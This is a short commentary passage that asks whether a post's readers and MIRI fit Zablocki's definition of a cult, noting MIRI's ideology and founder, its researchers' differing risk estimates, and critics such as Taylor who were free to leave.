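The post's readers are not a cult by Zablocki's definition. They don't belong to an organisation that demands anything of them. Several said in the comments that they would not work on alignment, and they lost at most a few votes for it. MIRI comes closer, because it has an ideology and a charismatic founder, and some of the people around it organised nearly their whole lives around its goals.

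Total commitment is the part of the definition that fits MIRI least well. The institute didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook, and their estimates of the risk varied widely. People could also leave and keep criticising it. Taylor did so, though it caused her some personal hardship, and half a year after publishing her account she was back on LessWrong, arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on his post.
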